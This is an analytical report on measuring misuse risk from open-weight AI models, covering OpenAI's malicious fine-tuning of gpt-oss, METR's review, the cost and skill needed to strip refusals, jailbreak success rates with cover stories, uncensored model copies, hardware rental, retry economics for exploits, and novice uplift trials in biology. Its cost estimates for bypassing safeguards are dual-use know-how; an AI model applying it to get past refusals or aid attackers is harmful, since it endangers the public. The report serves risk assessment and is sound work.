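OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method, but not to repeat the training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Most attackers lack them too, which is somewhat reassuring. But it also means that no one outside OpenAI confirmed that its engineers had brought out the model's full capabilities.

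METR's review was narrow. It could recommend better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, but only ones relevant to catastrophic risk that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers initially saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and test transcripts from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the company had first tried the method.

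METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check that its ProtocolQA results were reliable
- train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores changed when the model had more computing power to answer with
- state what money, skill and data it assumed an attacker would have
- separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by inability
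- explain what would make a model High

These requests improved the study. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had made models look better than they were, and it retested all of them on a corrected version. It also added training on finding mistakes in protocols, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts. Without this training, a critic could have said that the model failed the most important test because OpenAI hadn't trained it for that.

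The published counts of adopted recommendations don't quite match. METR says OpenAI counted nine of its 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The missing one is probably the request to explain the High threshold, which METR considered only partly addressed. In its model card, OpenAI counts the recommendations of all three reviewers together and says it acted on 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI must have divided or labelled the recommendations differently from METR, because if METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five, which is too few to include the six urgent ones that METR didn't make.

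METR's main complaint was about OpenAI's thresholds for calling a model High. It asked which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and why. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had set them before running the tests. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

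This is a serious gap in the evidence. Readers can see that gpt-oss beat experts on some biology tests and not on others, but they can't tell how close this brought it to High or check that OpenAI kept to its thresholds after seeing the scores. Some flexibility may be useful, since a company may add a better test at the last minute, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. METR suggested that a company could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them.

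METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage after OpenAI asked it to. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential, to show how the company had responded to the request about thresholds. METR's criticisms were still published, so the approval requirement doesn't make them less credible, but it does limit the evidence readers have for judging OpenAI's response.

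One urgent recommendation that OpenAI turned down, from an unnamed reviewer, was to measure what an attacker could do by combining models, using a closed model for whatever it was willing to answer and an open-weight model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little about real malicious ones. This is a fair objection to the proposed test, but the risk remains unmeasured. Even if gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it could be useful to an attacker for the questions that o3 declines.

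### Does OpenAI's failure mean that others would fail?

OpenAI reasons that if its own engineers couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous enough to count as High, attackers with worse tools couldn't either. Making one such version would have proved that it was possible, but the engineers' failure is harder to interpret because it shows only that the methods they tried didn't work.

Tse and colleagues want developers to treat adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Fine-tuning raises that bound, perhaps by a lot, but the true worst case could still be higher. OpenAI's model card is inconsistent about this. It describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but the hacking scores as probably lower bounds.

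The paper gives several reasons why someone else might do better. The training data was fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking puzzles covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also worked with basic tools. Earlier research had found that agents do better with software that helps them track a task and delegate parts of it to other agents, and specialised security tools might have helped too. Reinforcement learning is better at improving how a model uses its knowledge than at adding new knowledge, so an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

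A real attacker also has more time. OpenAI had a product to release, and it asked reviewers for changes it could make in about three weeks. People who download gpt-oss can work on it for years.

However, OpenAI's engineers were much better at this kind of training than most attackers are likely to be. They knew how the company had made gpt-oss and had a stronger model to learn from. An attacker would have to make up for lacking these advantages with better data or more time. The study is therefore good evidence that an ordinary criminal group could not have turned gpt-oss into a High-capability model in 2025. It is weaker evidence about a government, which could hire similar engineers and spend far more than OpenAI assumed.

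OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk could hold even if it undertrained gpt-oss somewhat. A better training method would probably also work on Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1, so it would make those existing models more dangerous too. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning on them, which already made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Undertraining is a bigger problem for the conclusion that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, because that threshold doesn't change when other models become more dangerous.

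In August 2025, the paper's abstract said that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the conference version ends by saying that the results led OpenAI to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This claim about marginal harm is easier to defend than a claim that nobody could make gpt-oss dangerous, but the paper warns that its results are noisy and that a series of small increases could eventually bring open-weight models to High.

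### What better post-training can add

Further post-training can add much more than the few points that OpenAI's hacking training added to gpt-oss. A year after OpenAI's study, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2 by substantially scaling up the post-training, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the model's ExploitBench score rose by 30 percentage points.

The kind of training seems to have mattered as well as the amount. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai said it had moved away from tasks that resemble coding exercises and towards "real units of expert work". Such practice might fix the weaknesses OpenAI saw in gpt-oss, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. GLM-5.3 also improved at ordinary programming, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, according to *GLM-5.3*. Some of its hacking ability may therefore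 have come from becoming a better agent in general, although Z.ai reportedly trained it to find vulnerabilities too.

GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that a model can still improve substantially after its developer has finished post-training it. GLM-5.2 was a finished model that the public could download, and further post-training more than doubled its scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two tests of building exploits. A worst-case estimate based on giving GLM-5.2 a little more training on puzzles would probably have been far too optimistic.

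GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do, because Z.ai built the model and had the staff, data and training systems to improve it. Z.ai may also have spent much more than the seven figures OpenAI assumed for its attacker. GLM-5.2's base model has 743 billion weights, according to KrASIA, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so it may have had more unused ability for training to bring out. No one has shown that gpt-oss would have improved as much with the same training.

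Few attackers now have a reason to try to make gpt-oss more dangerous. Someone who wants a model for hacking can download GLM-5.3, which is already better at it than gpt-oss was after OpenAI's training. An old estimate of a model's worst case matters less once stronger models are available for free. But an attacker who wants to train a model further will usually start with the best one available, so the developer of the leading open-weight model needs to allow for training methods that don't exist yet.

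## How accessible is the harmful capability?

The worst-case attacker OpenAI considered had a seven-figure budget and the skills to train models. Most people who download an open-weight model have neither, so how many people could achieve the same harmful capability has to be measured separately from the worst-case score.

There is no standard measure of how accessible a harmful capability is. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models only by test scores, and says that the factors it left out include how easy a model is to fine-tune and run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states what hardware the model needs, but as advice to users rather than in its safety section.

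Testers can measure the parts of accessibility separately. These are the cost of getting past the refusals, the skill this takes, the supply of already altered copies, the hardware needed to run the model, the price of a successful attempt, and how well the model works in different languages and media. A single combined score would hide differences between these parts, since a model can be cheap to alter but expensive to run.

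### What it costs to get past the refusals

Users can sometimes access a harmful capability without removing any safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it.

GLM-5.3 refuses if someone openly asks it to attack a critical system, as the technology writer Vonk (2026) explains in *Open weights, no brakes*. Anthropic tried three ways around this in a simulated setting, 50 times per variant. A cover story about a security exercise worked 64% of the time. A second trick, which requires control over how the model runs, worked 92% of the time. A version with its safeguards removed complied every time. The cover story costs nothing, and someone whose first attempt fails can reword it and ask again.

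A model's resistance to tricks meant to bypass its safeguards mainly hinders people who use it through a company's service. CAISI found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted such tricks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run the model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

Removing the safeguards from a large model costs more than rewording a request. Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to remove them from GLM-5.3, at a cost of roughly $4,400. In a footnote, Anthropic reportedly estimated that a team with previous experience would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, but nobody has reported doing it for that price. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,200 hours to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. If that is correct, removing the full model's safeguards could cost more.

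The two accounts also differ slightly on how well the removal worked. Vonk says the altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions than before. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the Flash version. These differences hardly matter for judging accessibility, because both accounts indicate that a person with a few thousand dollars could remove most of the refusals from one of the strongest open-weight models.

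Smaller or older models cost even less to alter. In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions the original had refused.

### How much skill it takes

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that altering a model used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI company. He says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times much the same. Software now automates the process for many models.

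His claim is more convincing for small, familiar models than for the largest new ones, which don't fit on a laptop. Anthropic's researchers, who are experts, still needed 2,200 GPU-hours. They estimate that a repeat attempt would take 73% less compute, which suggests that much of the original compute went into working out how to do it. A developer who reports the resources needed to remove safeguards should therefore say how experienced its testers were and include the failed attempts.

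An attacker also needs skills that automated tools for removing safeguards don't provide. Someone who wants to use a large model privately has to set up a server with several GPUs, ask useful questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out the instructions. Whether novices can act on the answers of a model that doesn't refuse is a separate question, which needs trials with people.

Testers could directly measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. They could ask people with different backgrounds to get a harmless answer that the model normally refuses to give, and record how many succeed, how long they take and what they spend. This would be more informative than calling a method "easy", because someone who has never used a command line may be unable to do what takes an engineer ten minutes.

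### Copies that someone else has altered

Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards because they can download a copy without them. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by suppressing the refusal signal, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

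The download figure comes from someone with an interest in his tool's popularity. It also doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, because one person may download several models or the same one repeatedly. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but a few popular models may account for most of the total.

The number of altered models is also uncertain. The total may be too high, because several entries may be the same model in different compressed formats, but it may also miss many altered models that have no obvious label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, describes how hard it is to identify them among the vast number of open models online. It traces which models people made by training, merging or compressing others.

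For a developer about to release a model, how soon a working altered copy will appear is more useful to know than the cost of removing the safeguards. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days, according to Vonk. The removal tool's developer says he altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Once a good copy is public, the cost of removal is no longer a barrier. If one team spends $1,200 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages $1.20 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it.

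Hosting sites could take these copies down, which would make them harder for casual users to find. But the tool's developer told NPR he is working to keep it accessible if that happens, and AISI notes that people can run existing copies without monitoring.

NPR found mostly anecdotes about what people do with altered models. Some people said they had used them to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research finding that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. All this is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the models helped.

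### Renting the hardware

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion weights. In the full version each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill about 1,950 gigabytes, which the GPUs have to hold while the model runs. Thinking Machines Lab also publishes a compressed version that stores each weight in about half a byte and needs at least 600 gigabytes, including some working space.

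The full version runs on 16 of NVIDIA's H200 chips and the compressed version on eight. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a suitable eight-chip cluster in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would rule out most individuals. But it also reports that one company rents out H200s for $3.79 an hour each. At that price, running Inkling would cost:

| Version of Inkling | Memory needed | H200 chips | One hour | Eight hours | 30 days |
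|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 TB | 16 | $61 | $485 | $43,700 |
| Compressed | 600 GB | 8 | $30 | $243 | $21,800 |

Hardware is therefore a serious barrier to someone who wants to own it, but a much smaller one to someone who needs it for only a few hours.

Tom's Hardware thinks cost may be the biggest obstacle for attackers. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on eight H200s would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes that the server handles one request at a time, at 100 tokens a second, but servers can normally handle many at once. If this one handled 20 at once, each at that speed, the job would take 14 hours and cost about $420.

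Many harmful uses also need far fewer tokens. Someone seeking advice might use 100,000 tokens in a long conversation, which would take about 17 minutes to generate and cost $8.42 even on the pessimistic assumption. The objection is stronger for long automated attacks, which can use hundreds of millions of tokens.

An attacker who rents hardware needs an account, a means of payment and enough skill to set up the model, and the rental company may keep records. An illegal service that runs altered models for its customers would remove most of these difficulties. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in such services, similar to the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. His prediction is plausible because criminals already build services on uncensored models. However, these services may not offer the most capable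 models, since running a very large model for many customers is expensive and gives the police a target.

Small models can run on an ordinary laptop. One with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. It also knows much less than Inkling, so the model that is easy to run on Schwartz's $400 laptop is a less capable one. Small models may not stay this weak. OpenAI warned in its study of gpt-oss that even small open models could reach its High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

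A developer that releases several sizes of a model should find the smallest one that can do each harmful task. If a model that runs on a laptop can do the task, the price of renting 16 H200s doesn't limit who has access to that capability.

### The price of a success

Attackers care about the cost of succeeding, which depends on both the price of an attempt and how often attempts work. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing a task each time, and one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

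1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, and the expected cost is the cost per try divided by p. If a try costs $2 and works 5% of the time, a success takes 20 tries and costs $40 on average. But 20 tries produce at least one success only 64% of the time. An attacker who wants a 90% chance needs enough money for 45 tries, or $90.

A cheap, unreliable model can cost less per success than a more reliable but expensive one. A model that succeeds 20% of the time at $80 a try costs an average of $400 per success, while one that succeeds 2% of the time at $2 a try costs $100.

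In Anthropic's work with GLM-5.3-Flash, the model used public information about known flaws to build a working exploit for Google Chrome in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Kumari. An attacker who wanted privacy would pay more, about $243 for eight hours on a rented server with eight H200s, although GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, may not need that much hardware.

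The $20.40 is the price of one successful session. If only one in five such sessions succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $102, plus 100 minutes of attention. That attention came from Anthropic's researchers, and a novice might not have known what to do with those 20 minutes. At $100 an hour, an expert's 20 minutes would cost $33, more than the model did. For skilled attackers, the time a model saves may matter more than the computing bill.

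### Why an average doesn't follow the retry curve

The retry formula works for a single task with a fixed chance of success. Benchmarks report an average over many tasks, some much harder than others, and putting that average into the formula gives results that are far too high.

If a model solves two of a test's ten puzzles 90% of the time and the other eight 1% of the time, its average success rate is about 19%. According to the formula, seven tries per puzzle should raise the average above 75%, but it would take 116. The model will usually solve the two easy puzzles within the first few tries, and each further try at one of the others has only a 1% chance of success.

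| Tries per puzzle | Predicted from the average | Actual share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 7 | 77% | 25% |
| 116 | Nearly 100% | 75% |

Z.ai's tests show something similar when a model gets more time. GLM-5.3 completed 105 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in two hours and only 130 in six, according to Z.ai figures reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen. If six hours were equivalent to three independent two-hour tries, each with the same 12% chance of success on every task, the model would have completed about 280. One long run isn't the same as three separate ones, but the gap is so large that differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain much of it.

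OpenAI allowed for diminishing returns when it estimated how far retries could take gpt-oss on its professional-level hacking puzzles. It used this formula:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

OpenAI describes α (alpha) as capturing the correlation between attempts. When α is 1, the formula is the ordinary one for independent retries. A lower α makes each extra try worth less. With an α of 0.5, 100 tries count as only 10 independent ones. Attempts may be correlated because the model keeps making the same mistake. A mixture of easy and hard puzzles also makes the success rate rise more slowly with extra tries.

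OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the puzzles if given 367 tries at each. At $1 a try, an attacker would spend up to $367 per puzzle, and less if an earlier try worked.

The figure of 367 is a rough estimate from a method that OpenAI calls naive. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every puzzle. If more than a quarter of the puzzles were impossible for it, no number of tries would reach 75%. A tester with enough money could check this assumption by running a few hundred tries on a sample of the unsolved puzzles. Even without that test, a developer could publish the success rate for each task as well as the average, so that readers could see whether the model succeeds occasionally on every task or consistently on only a few.

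Testers also need to report how many attempts they allowed. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench, while only 12% of Anthropic's attempts produced a complete exploit. Vonk explains that the figures differ because CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives partial credit.

### When retries are free and when they are risky

An attacker can easily retry if failure has no consequences and success is easy to recognise. Searching open-source software for flaws meets both conditions because the attacker works on their own copy, nobody sees the failed attempts, and a program can check whether an exploit works. OpenAI thinks well-resourced attackers may be able to make hundreds of attempts in this situation.

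On a live system, each failed attempt might alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker locked out. The attacker succeeds before being locked out about 69% of the time. If the chance of success per attempt is only 1%, this falls to about 17%, however much the attacker spends.

Many attacks combine private attempts with live ones. For example, an attacker can develop an exploit in private, over as many tries as it takes, then use it once on the real target. A test that allows many tries is right for developing the exploit, and a test that allows only one or two is better for the live attack. The risk of being noticed during live retries is less of a deterrent to criminals who can move on to another victim.

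In biology, a user can ask again just as easily, but may not be able to tell which answer is right. In a hacking puzzle, finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked. A novice with ten different explanations of a failed experiment can check them only by repeating the experiment, which takes time and materials. One possible workaround is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. OpenAI tested this with gpt-oss, and scores on its tacit knowledge and troubleshooting tests did not improve. Counting a biology question as solved if any one of many answers is correct would therefore overstate what a novice could get from the model.

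### Languages, pictures and speech

A model is less useful to people who can't easily communicate with it. Inkling accepts text, pictures and recordings, while gpt-oss accepts only text. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to describe, but could show Inkling a photograph.

Inkling scored 73.5% on MMMU Pro, a test of difficult questions about pictures, and 91.4% on VoiceBench, which tests responses to speech. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.0% and 94.3%. These results suggest that users of an open-weight model no longer have to rely on text. They don't show how well Inkling would interpret a photograph of a laboratory dish, because the tests cover ordinary subjects.

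Inkling scored 88.7% on Global-MMLU-Lite, a test of general knowledge in several languages, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.3%. An average can hide poor results in less common languages, and Thinking Machines Lab warns that Inkling may perform unevenly across languages and dialects.

Language and medium can affect both a model's refusals and its ability. Thinking Machines Lab says it examined whether Inkling behaved safely across text, sound and images, but the model card has no separate scores for each. Separate scores would help people who use the released version. Once someone has removed the safeguards, the model's ability in the attacker's language is what matters. Developers could measure this by translating a harmless proxy test, such as the questions about failed laboratory procedures, and could report the score in each language.

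A model's tone may also make it easier to use. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some altered models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement. He worries about the effect on isolated people. Neither refusal rates nor tests of technical knowledge would measure this.

### A sample report

A developer could report accessibility by estimating what different attackers could do with a realistic budget. The sample below, for a large open-weight model, uses the costs of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards and a price of about $30 an hour to rent eight H200s. The budgets are illustrative, except for the funded group's, which is at the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed.

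| | Novice | Skilled individual | Funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $500 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Way past the refusals | Rewords requests or downloads an altered copy, at no cost | Downloads a copy, or removes the safeguards for $1,200 to $4,400 | Removes the safeguards and trains the model further |
| Hardware | A laptop for a small model, or 16 hours' rental for a large one | About five days' rental after spending $1,200 on removal | About 45 rented servers for a month |
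| Likely obstacle | Setting up a large model and spotting wrong answers | Computing time for long attacks | Training data and expert staff |
| Version to test | Popular altered copies, including small ones | The model with safeguards removed | The model after malicious fine-tuning |
| Scores to report | First answers, in several languages | Success on each task after 1, 10 and 100 tries | Success on each task after hundreds of private tries, and after one live try |

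The table needs a date because its entries can change even if the original weights don't. If rental prices fell, all three attackers could afford more computing time. If a funded group published its further-trained model, a novice could download it the same day, and testers would have to add that version to the novice's column.

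## How well do test scores predict real-world harm?

A benchmark score covers only the first part of the process that leads to harm. Even with an altered copy of a model and enough rented computing power, an attacker needs the model to give a correct answer, must recognise that answer and act on it, and must then succeed against people who are trying to prevent the attack.

### From a score to a completed attack

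The table shows what an attacker needs besides a capable model.

| Need | In biology | In hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Delicate laboratory work that people learn mostly by practice | Little, if the model can run the commands itself |
| Materials | Equipment, supplies and somewhere to work | Computing power and initial access to the target |
| Persistence | Weeks or months of failed experiments | Many attempts, which a computer can repeat cheaply |
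| A way past defenders | Suppliers' checks, police and public health services | Security staff and software that respond to an attack |
| Luck | A result that holds up outside the laboratory | A victim with the right weakness |

Written biology tests cover none of the needs in the table. Hacking tests cover more of them than biology tests do, because the model carries out the attack itself, but most don't include defenders.

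Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had the hardware and some expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A coding benchmark could have measured how well Claude writes software, but it could not have predicted whether the rocket would fly or whether the group would keep trying.

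Harm may not rise in proportion to the help people get from AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI. One possible reason is that accidents or trained scientists could also cause such an outbreak, and neither depends on what novices can do. The doubling is a forecast, not a measurement.

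### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about hands-on skill comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

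The tasks used harmless materials to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions or teacher. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

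The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to them partway through. All were closed models, but they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. This made them more like downloaded models, although switching off classifiers doesn't remove the refusals a model has been trained to give.

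Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI showed no benefit on this measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

In the AI group, 53 of 77 people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. It passed among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 51 of 64 succeeded in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the internet group. AI probably did help with this task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

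### Why nine successes settle so little

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31 people) would complete the core tasks. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for novices with and without AI.

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group would have needed 13 successes to pass the trial's significance test against the internet group's five, or about 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success from AI.

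The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't establish whether AI helps novices make viruses, because its results are compatible with AI making them much less successful or more than twice as successful.

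A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is 700 people attending a laboratory for eight weeks, more than four times as many as in the largest trial so far.

The trial provides better evidence about absolute ability than about uplift. Four of 77 participants succeeded with AI, which suggests that the true success rate under these conditions was probably no higher than about 13%. Even with the laboratory provided, the leading models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent virologists in eight weeks. However, five people managed the core tasks with only the internet for help.

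### What partial progress adds

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

The researchers chose this post-hoc analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Even so, a tenfold uplift on an ordinary laboratory task would be very hard to reconcile with these data, though a doubling would not.

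People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, that can put that group ahead at every later step. Still, the pattern suggests that some people in the AI group might have finished with more time.

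The participants' records help explain why AI didn't help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a careful hand movement or a healthy cell looks like. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the internet group increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

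### Novices gain much more on written tests

A second trial used models of the same generation on computer-based tasks and found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

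On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts without it scored 22%. Yet the models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices must have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or chosen badly between models that disagreed.

People with AI were also bad at knowing when they were wrong. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses a few marks on a written test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory, and the person might never discover it.

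In one virology task, both groups had the scientific paper that the problem was based on, and AI gave no advantage. The score was 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that access to the paper made most of AI's help redundant. The result isn't very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it illustrates how the size of uplift generally depends on what the comparison group already has.

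The models in this trial had their safeguards on, and 89.6% of the people using them gave no sign of trouble with refusals. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. Many of the problems were exam questions, which are unlikely to trigger a refusal. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have been refused more often.

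The two trials are compatible because AI can make a novice much better at answering biology questions without making them much better at laboratory work. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score correctly indicated that o3 could help novices answer such questions, but it was a poor predictor of who would finish the laboratory tasks.

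### Other trials and the models they used

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are so old. RAND asked people to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 improved people's answers to questions about creating a biological threat. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. The table compares them with the two recent trials.

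| Trial | Participants | Models | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people with varied experience | Two unnamed models | On, and refusals caused difficulty | No significant difference in the plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | GPT-4 | Reduced, in a research version | Small gains, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of 2025 | On | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
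| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Classifiers off | Four successes with AI, five without |

Developers also run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Opus 4. They criticise earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable.

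These developer trials measured planning. The only laboratory trials of novices before Active Site's were small, and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants. No published laboratory trial of novices has used a model released in 2026.

The laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old, and it comes from closed models. It is still relevant to open-weight models of that period, because SecureBio found that OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on written tests. It is much less relevant to today's models. GPT-5.6 Sol has since outscored every human expert on three of SecureBio's tests, and nobody knows whether a novice with that model would do better in a laboratory.

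### Where scores exaggerate the danger

Experts write most biology benchmarks, and their questions are much clearer than a novice's would be. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers.

The tasks are also simpler than real work. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and let people attempt some of the tasks separately. An attacker would have to find a place to work, buy supplies without attracting attention and make each step work with the next. Most of the nine people who completed the core tasks might not have been able to do all that as well.

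This means the trial's success rates overstate what novices could achieve in the real world, but its estimate of the uplift from AI could be too high or too low. The real uplift is smaller than the estimate if AI is useless for setting up a laboratory, but if AI is good at it, the trial missed some of the uplift.

Hacking scores exaggerate for a similar reason, since nobody defends most of the simulated networks.

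### Where scores understate it

Weak elicitation is the most obvious cause of scores that are too low. The novices in both recent trials got less help from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. People may get better at using AI, and better software could help them sooner. Participants also had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker would have neither limit.

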